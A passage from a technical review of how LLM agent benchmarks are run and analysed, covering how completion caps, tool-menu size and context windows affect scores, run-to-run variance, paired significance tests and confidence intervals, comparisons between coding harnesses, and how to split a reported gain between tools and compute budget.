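| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6% | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.5% | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | −3.1 | −2.1 |

For the first six models, raising the cap shrank the average loss from 43.7 points to 2.7, an interaction of 41.0 points. The high cap cut off at most 1.4% of their large-menu episodes. Under the low cap, a ranking of these models on a 128-tool menu would mostly have reflected how much they write before acting.

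An earlier test with a cap of 4,096 tokens could easily have suggested that the budget mattered little. The higher cap reduced the average loss for the two often-truncated configurations only from 23.6 to 21.3 points, but it still cut off 20% to 25% of their large-menu episodes. A factorial experiment can miss a large interaction if its highest budget is still too low, which is a good reason to check the logs for truncation before concluding that a budget doesn't matter.

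The completion cap doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points although the cap cut off only 0.7% of its large-menu episodes. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was never cut off in the main runs, did slightly better with the large menu when the menu shrank after the first choice, but lost 16.7 points when the menu stayed full. The higher cap was tested only with the shrinking menu, so it is unknown how much of the 17.5-point loss with a permanently full menu a higher cap would remove.

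### Reading the failure count

Of the 20,408 episodes that the exact grader scored, 3,725 failed.

| How the failed episode ended | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reply cut off at the completion cap | 1,068 | 28.7% |
| Token budget or call limit exceeded | 1,863 | 50.0% |
| Stopped because success had become impossible | 477 | 12.8% |
| Wrong conclusion | 204 | 5.5% |
| Other breach of the rules | 113 | 3.0% |

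Of the runs that failed, 91.5% ended because they hit a harness limit. This share depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, and 896 of the failures come from tasks that need 30 calls, where nearly every agent ran out of tokens. Across the four combinations that pair the smallest or largest menu with the shortest or longest workflow, the share was 86.9%.

These figures show how episodes ended, but not whether the limits caused the failures. An agent that wastes three calls on the wrong records exceeds the call limit, but most people would consider that the model's mistake. The harness is more likely to be at fault when a reply is cut off in the middle of useful reasoning.

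The grader labelled 849 failures as "selection", but the agent made no tool call in any of those episodes, and the completion cap had cut off 838 of them. The grader checks the obligations in order, and a reply that ends before any call fails selection first because the agent hasn't used the required tools. A developer who took the label to mean that the agent chose the wrong tool might rewrite the tool descriptions when the agent only needed a higher cap.

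Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could identify which pressure caused a failure from the recorded obligation and flag. They used cases in which an agent passed the basic task and failed under exactly one of three pressures. A simple lookup from the record identified the pressure with 48.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Counting the agent's tool calls did at least as well, at 54.8%.

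### Zero success at 30 calls

In a separate test, the deciding facts are at the end of a chain of records, each of which names the next. Twenty configurations attempted four families at each chain length.

| Calls required | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 85.0% |
| 30 | 0.0% |

The token budget explains the drop, although the drop looks like a limit on how long a chain the models can follow. When 14 calls were required, no episode exceeded 128,000 tokens. When 30 calls were required, 69 of the 80 episodes did, and none got past 23 calls. The median episode had used 132,392 tokens after 20 calls. Even if later calls used no more tokens than earlier ones, 30 calls would take about 199,000 tokens.

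Another experiment shows that the tasks could be completed within the token budget. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that follows the chain and makes the calls in the model's place. On new 30-call tasks, 17 configurations solved none of 408 episodes by themselves and 96.6% with the program. Average use fell from 130,468 tokens to 21,159, because the model made only about one of the 30 calls. The researchers didn't raise the token budget, so nobody knows how many models could have followed the chain alone with more tokens.

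The tasks are synthetic, and most conditions in the main experiment ran only once per configuration. When the researchers repeated some conditions three times, 12.1% gave mixed results. The menu effect was also weaker in ToolSandbox, the existing simulated-phone benchmark described earlier. There, showing all the tools to 12 configurations lowered full success by 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. It also added about 16,900 tokens per episode, which might cause failures under a tighter budget.

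OSWorld-MCP provides evidence that a long menu of tools can hurt in another way. It normally shows the agent only tools relevant to the application in use. When Jia and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Among tasks that a tool makes more efficient, the share the agent solved with a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. The agent also averaged fewer steps, 8.8 instead of 11.4, so running out of steps probably doesn't explain the lower score. The researchers attribute the drop to the long descriptions, which they say made the model less likely to use tools. However, shuffling the filtered tools raised the score by 2.2 points, so tool order or chance could account for part of the 5-point loss. They tested the full menu only with this model and this step limit.

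### When the conversation no longer fits

A model's context window is the most text it can take in during one call, including the tool results so far. Reaching this limit, like reaching the completion cap, can end an episode before the agent has finished. A harness can delay this by shortening old material.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of one coding harness. The basic version keeps the whole conversation and stops when it no longer fits in the context window. Once the prompt reaches half the window, the modified version cuts the middle out of all but the four newest tool results. It also warns the agent about repeated failing commands or a lack of progress, and prevents a few common command errors. Both versions ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 480 seconds per attempt.

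| Context window | Basic version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 solved | 72 solved |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 solved | 87 solved |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 solved | 101 solved |

In the smallest window, the modified version did almost as well as the basic version did in a window twice the size. It had no advantage in the largest window, where neither version ran out of room. Three other models also did better with the modified version in the smallest window, each solving 9 to 31 more tasks.

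With the smallest window, the modified version's runs continued after the basic ones had stopped, and it processed 80.7 million prompt tokens against 37.8 million, so its gain doesn't show that it uses computation better. Lewis changed several features together, so the gain can't be attributed to shortening alone. Each version attempted each task once, and the runs for the three windows took place at different times, which makes comparisons between rows less reliable than comparisons within them.

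On FeatureBench, another coding benchmark, some of the benefit remained in the large window. The average share of required tests that the agent repaired rose from 10.5% to 19.6% in a window of 47,104 tokens, and from 23.9% to 30.7% in a window of 262,144 tokens. The number of fully solved tasks hardly changed in either window. The large-window runs compared an earlier modified version with a later basic one, so other differences in the code may explain part of the remaining gain.

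Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested context handling more systematically in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness with replaceable parts and ran four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in 176 settings. Four of their five strategies delete old tool results, summarise old messages or do both, and the fifth does nothing. The table shows the four strategies' average advantage over doing nothing.

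| Context window | SWE-bench: advantage in points | SWE-bench: runs that overflowed with no strategy | Terminal-Bench: advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 78.7% | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | – | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | – | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 8.7% | 2.8 |

No run overflowed under any of the four strategies. Their advantage shrinks as overflow becomes rarer, so most of it comes from keeping the episode going. One strategy also let the model retrieve deleted results, but models rarely did so, and that strategy scored no better than deletion alone.

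The size of the context window can reverse the ranking of two models. With no context handling, the largest Nemotron-3 model, with 550 billion parameters, solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks in the smallest window, while the 30-billion version solved 9.4%. In the largest window, the larger model solved 59.8% and the smaller one 24.8%. Averages across models also hide some gains from context handling that persist in larger windows. At 128,000 tokens, the large Nemotron still gained about 6 points from it, while the small one gained almost nothing.

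### Which effects fade with a larger budget

The experiments that varied a budget can be compared by the interaction they found.

| Change | Budget that was raised | Effect, low budget | Effect, high budget | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu from 8 to 128 tools, six configurations | Completion cap, 1,024 to 16,384 | −43.7 | −2.7 | +41.0 |
| Context handling, SWE-bench, four models | Window, 32,000 to 128,000 | +35.7 | +2.7 | −33.0 |
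| Lewis's modified harness, SWE-bench | Window, 20,480 to 262,144 | +17.2 | −0.6 | −17.8 |
| Lewis's modified harness, FeatureBench tests repaired | Window, 47,104 to 262,144 | +9.1 | +6.8 | −2.3 |
| Adding tools in OSWorld-MCP, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps, 15 to 50 | +13.1 | +13.9 | +0.8 |

As budgets grow, the effects that fade most come from changes that make an agent hit a limit or help it avoid one. The tools in OSWorld-MCP mostly help in some other way, perhaps by replacing clicks that the agent gets wrong, so extra steps can't make up for not having them. ToolBottleneckBench is a clearer case. With 2,048 tools, a simple word-matching search shortlisted all the required ones for only 19.4% of tasks, while a search that first picks the right application did so for 77.8%. The search runs before the model does, so a larger token budget can't improve the shortlist.

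Fan and colleagues measured two other effects in the component study only at the largest window. Making the agent maintain a written plan raised the smallest Nemotron's SWE-bench score by 11.6 points. It lowered the largest model's score by 2.0 points but reduced its costs by about 30%. Replacing the file and search tools with a bare command line lowered the smallest model's score from 25.2% to 10.2% and raised the largest's from 65.8% to 69.4%. These effects might grow or shrink in a smaller window, and the researchers acknowledge that finding out would take a full factorial experiment.

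The effect of tools can also shrink as the budget grows because scores can't exceed 100%. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents use a budget of observations and experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome. Without analysis tools, they identified exactly the right causes in 17% of cases with the smallest budget and 78% with the largest, which was 125 times larger. With four basic statistical tools, they did better on the smallest budget than agents without tools did on the largest. The tools therefore add more than 61 points at the smallest budget but can add at most 22 at the largest, an interaction of at least 39 points. A second set of tools, for checking conclusions about causes, made no difference at either budget.

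Such an interaction may appear on one scale but not on another. Suppose a tool triples the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. It raises a score of 50% to 75%, but a score of 90% only to 96.4%. The gain shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6.4, although the odds triple in both cases. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, warns that changing the scale can remove some interactions. A reversal, such as the one between the two Nemotron models, remains under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores.

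The logs in ToolBottleneckBench directly support the explanation, because the cut-off replies disappear along with the loss. A researcher who can't run every combination can choose which to run by checking the logs for cut-off replies. If replies tend to hit the completion cap when menus are long, the researcher should test each menu size at both a lower and a higher cap. The higher cap should be high enough that almost no replies are cut off.

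## Telling a real difference from a rerun

The 40-point gap that a low completion cap caused in ToolBottleneckBench is hard to miss, but most published gains are only a few points. Two runs of the same configuration on the same tasks usually get different scores, and the difference can be that large. Before crediting a gain to a new tool or harness, a researcher has to measure how much identical runs tend to differ.

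### Why identical runs come apart

At each point in its reply, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make every run the same.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent's benchmark score repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two harnesses, both at temperature 0 and at the temperatures the models' developers suggest. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and it was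 never smaller at temperature 0 than at the suggested temperature.

One cause is rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in those digits can change which one the software picks. Timing can also affect the result, since a command that finishes just within its time limit on an idle machine may time out on a busy one.

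A tiny difference then grows, because the model reads its own earlier text at every step. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

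With one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs began to differ at the 5th token with the usual temperature and at the 56th with temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 also cut the model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 to make runs repeatable may therefore get a lower score and still see the runs differ.

### Flips and paired comparisons

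A rerun repeats the same configuration on the same tasks. A task flips if it passes in one run and fails in the other. The flip rate is (b + c) / N, where b tasks pass only in the first run, c pass only in the second, and N is the number of tasks.

Two runs can have similar scores even if many tasks flip between passing and failing. If three of 45 tasks pass only in the first run and three others only in the second, the scores are identical but the flip rate is 13%. In six runs with GPT-4, *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding harness, scored between 17.3% and 18.7% but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so the set of solved tasks must have varied between runs.

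If an agent passes a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). Tasks that it always or never solves don't flip, and those it solves half the time flip most. If the tasks vary independently and the flip rate is F, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of

√(F / N)

With F = 13% and 45 tasks, this is about 5.4 points. With F = 7% and 445 tasks, it is about 1.3.

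A paired comparison applies the same logic to two different configurations, giving both the same tasks and comparing the outcomes task by task. If each configuration had its own random set of 45 tasks and solved half of them, the standard deviation of the difference would be 10.5 points, because one set might be harder. Pairing removes that source of error, and if the two configurations disagree on 13% of tasks, the standard deviation is again about 5.4 points.

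### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's exact test asks whether the disagreements favour one configuration more than chance would. Suppose configurations A and B attempt 45 tasks, with these invented results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 20 | 8 |
| A fails | 2 | 15 |

A solves 28 tasks and B solves 22, a lead of 13.3 points. The test excludes the 35 tasks that both solved or both failed. Only one configuration solved each of the other ten. If neither is better, that one is as likely to be A as B, like a coin toss. The probability that A solves at least eight of the ten is then (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 0.055. B could have led by as much, so the test doubles this to p = 0.109. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, so by that standard A's lead is not significant.

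The same six-task lead would be significant if B had won none of the disagreements. A sweep of six has p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, while a sweep of five has p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. On 45 tasks, then, even a configuration that never loses a task to its rival has to lead by about 13 points. Each loss raises the bar:

| Tasks only B solves | Tasks only A must solve for p < 0.05 | Lead on 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
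| 0 | 6 | 13.3 points |
| 1 | 8 | 15.6 points |
| 2 | 10 | 17.8 points |
| 3 | 12 | 20.0 points |

Liu and Han calculated how often the test would detect a real difference if two harnesses disagree on 14% of tasks. With 45 tasks, it would detect a 13-point difference about half the time, and even the largest possible difference only 62% of the time. With 447 tasks, it would detect a 5.2-point difference 80% of the time.

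Many comparisons are too small for this test. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models once in each of three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. The largest difference between two harnesses with the same model was 8 points, or four tasks. A four-task lead can't be significant, because p is lowest when the harnesses disagree on only those four tasks, and even then it is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

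### Intervals from resampled tasks

An interval gives the range of differences compatible with the data. To build one, the researcher scores each task +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. A program draws 45 of these scores at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For the invented example above, the interval runs from roughly 0 to 27 points.

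With so few disagreements, resampling is slightly more likely than the exact test to indicate a real difference. Vats and Golev report an interval from 0 to 18 points for their largest difference and count it as excluding zero, although zero is its lower endpoint.

Resampling also shows whether a lead depends on a few tasks. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, but by 0.300 on one of those tasks. Some resamples leave such a task out and others include it twice, which widens the interval.

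If a researcher has several runs, all attempts at a task must stay together in the resampling, because three attempts at one task are not three tasks. For k runs of each configuration, the variance of the average difference is

(V_tasks + V_reruns / k) / N

where V_tasks measures how much the true difference varies from task to task and V_reruns how much chance adds in a single run. More reruns shrink only the second term. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) took reruns to an extreme, with 52 runs of each pairing of model and harness on a single task. That design measures chance variation on the task precisely, but it can't show how the pairing would do on other tasks.

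Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison needs. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each configuration. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so a 1-point gain takes 36. These figures are for a fixed set of 500 tasks, so they apply to comparing agents on SWE-bench Verified, not on bug fixing in general.

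### Many comparisons, and differences that are small

Comparing three harnesses in pairs on each of seven models takes 21 tests. If no harness were better than another and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

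A rerun is still needed when a difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the harnesses mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The second difference had p = 0.008, or 0.024 after correction for three pairs. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and p rose to 0.16. With only the second run, a laboratory would have reported a harness effect.

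The opposite mistake is to read "not significant" as "equal". *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's own harness with deepagents, which works with any company's models, by running Claude Opus 4.8 in each harness twice on each of 80 private tasks. Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −10.0 to +7.5, so the result is compatible with a 10-point disadvantage.

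To show that a difference is small, a researcher chooses a margin, such as 5 points, and checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. If it does, the configurations are equivalent within that margin. Researchers usually use a 90% interval, which amounts to testing each limit at the 5% level. Arjmandi's result fails this test with a 5-point margin, while some of Liu and Han's results pass with a 2-point margin.

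### Seven models in three harnesses

*What Does a Harness Buy?* compares Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, judging the differences between them against the differences between reruns. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the conversation. The other two have separate file tools and long instructions, and they shorten the conversation when it gets too long. All runs were offline. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which the benchmark's annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted the other 447.

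The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each configuration solved, with reruns after the comma. Liu and Han left out attempts that failed for technical reasons, so two runs cover fewer than 45.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
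| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness is consistently best. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks each in the second.

A rerun flipped 13% of the hard tasks at the median. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. Equal flip rates don't prove that harnesses make no difference, because six flips in one direction and three in each direction both count as 13%. Liu and Han therefore checked whether each harness kept winning the same tasks. For the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five cases and the winner changed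 in seven, which is about what coin tosses would give.

On the larger set, two harnesses running the same model were equivalent within 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han first planned a margin of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after these runs, when they knew how small a difference the set could detect. A stricter margin makes equivalence harder to claim, so this change does little harm, though loosening the margin at that stage would have been a serious problem.

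The results were similar on tasks other than bug fixing, though only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was tested on them. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the three harnesses were equivalent within 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

### Where the harness did matter

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. Its replies were capped at 32,000 tokens, and when a reply hit the cap, OpenCode let the episode end. This happened in 34 episodes, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code hit its own cap in 52 episodes, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one episode ended there. When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either harness had hit a limit or lost an attempt to a technical fault, OpenCode's deficit shrank by about half.

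They then tried to repair OpenCode by adding Claude Code's prompt to continue. They took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed with a cut-off reply or without editing any files, and ran them twice more with and without the addition. The repaired version passed 63.4% of attempts, and the unchanged version passed 58.5%. Most of the recovery was due to chance, since some tasks that fail once will pass when rerun. Without the unchanged version as a control, all of the recovery would have seemed to come from the prompt.

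With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This was the largest of 21 comparisons, so it may overstate the true effect. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Some settings matter in only one harness. Switching off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning lowered its hard-task score by 11.1 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it slightly in the other two harnesses.

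Costs differed much more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, which is not a detectable difference. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode about 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent about 800. But the harness that sends the fewest isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the three harnesses cost within 8% of each other.

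*A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that HarnessTax, a study by researchers at Berkeley and Arena, reached a similar result with seven models and three attempts at each task. Changing the harness moved pass rates by a few points and multiplied costs.

Such cost ratios also need checking. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. Their figures for Qwen 3.6 Plus imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn. That is very little for an agent that rereads its instructions and conversation each time, so Goose's counter may be omitting some tokens. Arjmandi had to correct an earlier version of his study because some harnesses include cached tokens, which are billed at a discount, in their input count and others don't. His software had overstated the cost of deepagents roughly five-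 to eightfold.

### Studies with much larger effects

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 offline tasks, such as maintaining code, analysing data and writing business documents. Averaged over the models, the harness NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Each score is a task-completion score multiplied by a mark that a language model gives the agent's working process. The completion scores alone differ by 21.6 points, so the language-model judge is not the main source of the gap.

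Liu and Han object that Harness-Bench ran each configuration only once. This is a fair criticism of its results for single models, but not of the 23.8-point gap between NanoBot and OpenClaw. Each harness's average covers 106 × 8 = 848 attempts. Even if every attempt were a coin toss between 0 and 100, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, which is too small for chance to explain the gap.

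Unequal adapters are a more likely cause. An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark on which changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4. Liu and Han note that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference about twice as large as the one between harnesses. Yao and colleagues started from each harness's default settings and enabled only the permissions and tools that the tasks required, so some harnesses may have fitted the benchmark better than others. They describe their results as measurements of whole configurations and don't attribute the gap to any one mechanism.

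In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of research questions that need web searches, files and calculations, with three attempts per question. One harness was a plain loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third wrote a plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The effect of the harness also differed between models (p < 0.0001).

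The plain loop, however, had a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two harnesses gave Opus almost equal advantages over the plain loop (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), so the tools may explain much of the gap. The 28-point gap also excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in fetching web pages. Counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. Tools can't explain every difference, because on the easier questions Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% when it planned first, clearly less than with the planner, actor and rater, which had the same tools.

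Starace's main measure is the best harness's score minus the worst's, which can never be negative. Three identical harnesses would still produce a positive gap by chance, so an interval that excludes zero, as GPT-5.5's narrowly does, is not evidence of an effect.

### Weaker models or different tasks

Capable models might compensate for a poor harness, in which case studies of weaker models would show larger effects. Starace predicted this but found the opposite on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of the five models. In Liu and Han's study, the clearest effects involved Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which were neither the weakest nor the strongest of the seven models. Claude Opus 5.5's scores hardly depended on the harness, but it solved over 93% of the larger set with all three harnesses, which leaves little room for a difference.

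The tasks seem to matter more. In Arjmandi's study, Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest tasks. The two results nearly cancel:

(61 × (−9.0) + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

Arjmandi split the tasks after seeing the data, so a new experiment needs to confirm the pattern. He also favored tasks on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses, each running its own company's model, had disagreed in a first run. These made up 30% of his 80 tasks, compared with 9% of the full collection, so the averages don't describe typical tasks.

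Agents may do better on specialised work with a specialised harness. In *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch. The gains were mainly on tasks that require many steps and intermediate programs. The choice of harness can also matter when limits are tight, as when Lewis's modified harness kept episodes going in a small context window. Liu and Han chose mature coding harnesses with large context windows, so one would expect only small differences on bug fixing.

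The range of harnesses in a study also affects the result. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that the choice of harness moved one model's accuracy by up to 44 points across 18 pairings. Some of those pairings apparently don't work in a loop. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the average effects of models spanned 45.1 points, while those of harnesses spanned 8.7. Such averages can hide large effects in particular pairings, as happened with OpenCode.

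*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, separates these sources of variation. In its simplest form, the score of model m in harness h on run r is

s = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun variation

With only one run per pairing of model and harness, an interaction between the two can't be separated from chance variation between runs. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek changed from benchmark to benchmark. Chance alone would change some of the winners even if all the harnesses were equally good, so measuring how much of the pattern is a real interaction requires reruns.

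However, reruns don't expose errors that occur in every run. Liu and Han's early agents would have downloaded the published fixes again, a mismatched parser would have hidden the same tool calls, and a machine with too little memory would have stopped the same programs.

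## Taking apart a reported gain

A difference that persists across reruns is unlikely to be luck, but it can still have several causes. A new agent often has more tools and a larger budget than the old one, and sometimes easier tasks. In *Proof of Time*, a test of how well agents in an offline sandbox can forecast scientific developments, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain that reports of agent gains often fail to separate these three causes. To separate them, a researcher needs scores for combinations of tools, budget and tasks that the main result leaves out.

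### Splitting 25 points between tools and compute

Suppose a laboratory's old agent has no tools and a small budget, while its new one has tools and a large budget. The model and the tasks are the same, and the score rises from 30% to 55%. Two more runs complete the table, again with invented numbers:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 30% | 40% |
| Tools | 34% | 55% |

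If the laboratory adds the tools first, they raise the score by 4 points and the larger budget then adds 21. If it enlarges the budget first, the budget adds 10 points and the tools then add 15. Both accounts are correct, and both sum to 25. Changing only the order of the ablations can therefore make the tools look almost four times as valuable.

The order matters because tools and budget interact:

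I = (55 − 40) − (34 − 30) = 11 points

Tools alone add 4 points and budget alone adds 10. The other 11 appear only when the agent has both.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them:

tools: (4 + 15) / 2 = 9.5 points

budget: (21 + 10) / 2 = 15.5 points

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. By convention, it gives each factor half of the interaction. Adding the tools raises the score by 4 or 15 points, depending on the budget, so the 9.5-point average is only useful next to the four scores. With a third factor, such as a new agent design, there are eight combinations to run and six orders of adding the factors to average over.

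### The same agent on easier tasks

Now suppose that half the tasks behind the 55% are easy and half are hard, and that the agent solves 75% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Another laboratory tests the same agent on a set in which 70% of the tasks are easy:

0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 35 = 55%

0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 35 = 63%

The second score is 8 points higher, although the agent hasn't changed.

The remedy is to weight both agents' results by the same mix of tasks. If the old agent solved 45% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, it scores 30% on the even mix and 36% on the easier one. A paper that compares the old agent on the even mix with the new agent on the easier mix reports a gain of 33 points. With the same mix for both agents, the gain is 25 points (even) or 27 (easier). Neither figure is the true gain, because the agent improved by 30 points on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones,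 and the overall gain falls between these depending on the mix. Reporting the score for each difficulty band lets readers calculate the gain for the mix they expect in their own work.

Testing agents on different mixes of easy and hard tasks can reverse their ranking. An agent that solves 65% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones is 10 points worse than the new agent in both bands. Yet it scores 53% on the 70/30 mix, while the new agent scores 43% on a set with only 20% easy tasks.

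Reweighting works only if "easy" and "hard" mean the same thing in both sets. The researcher should define the bands by something other than the results under comparison, such as the number of calls a task requires. If "hard" means "the old agent failed it", the old agent scores zero on hard tasks by definition, and almost any other agent, or even a rerun of the old one, will seem to have improved there. Running both agents on the same tasks is simpler where possible.

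Every average contains a choice of weights, even when all models attempt the same tasks. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, tested agents on 203 life-science tasks at three levels: checking data, verifying analyses and forming hypotheses. At the second level they average within each family of tasks before averaging across families, so that large families don't dominate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished almost level overall, with 75.8 and 75.6, but their strengths differ:

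| Level | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking data | 79 | 80.1 | 85.3 |
| Verifying analyses | 102 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Forming hypotheses | 22 | 70.0 | 63.0 |

The overall score is a geometric mean of the three levels, which penalises a weak level more than an ordinary average does. An ordinary average of the figures in the table would put Opus ahead by 0.3 points, and an average weighted by the number of tasks would put it ahead by about 2.7. The models differ much more in cost than in score, with Sol using a third as many tokens as Opus and costing 29% as much per task.

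### A gain that depends on the question

*Proof of Time* shows how much an average gain can depend on the task mix. Its agents get stored records from before a cutoff date and predict what happened afterwards, for example which of four papers received the most citations. Ye and colleagues compared agents that could send up to 50 messages with the same models answering directly. Accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds on questions about professors' research and by about 10 points on citations. It hardly changed on awards for papers, and it was close to the maximum either way on benchmark results. The average gain is roughly 19 points if the four kinds of question are weighted equally, but it would be roughly 34 if half the questions were about professors.

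Even the large gain on professors reflects access to evidence as well as the ability to search it, because the models that answered directly couldn't see the stored records. A control could separate the two by pasting the relevant records into the prompt, much as the lookup tool did for the database agent described earlier. The near-zero baseline is also suspicious, since many of these questions are multiple-choice and guessing should score above zero. The models may have declined to answer or chosen "None" when they had no evidence.

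Larger message limits improved accuracy for most models. But the agents often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the direct answers, and the study didn't test models without tools using a comparable amount of computation, which is the 40% cell in the invented example.

### Retrying as a baseline

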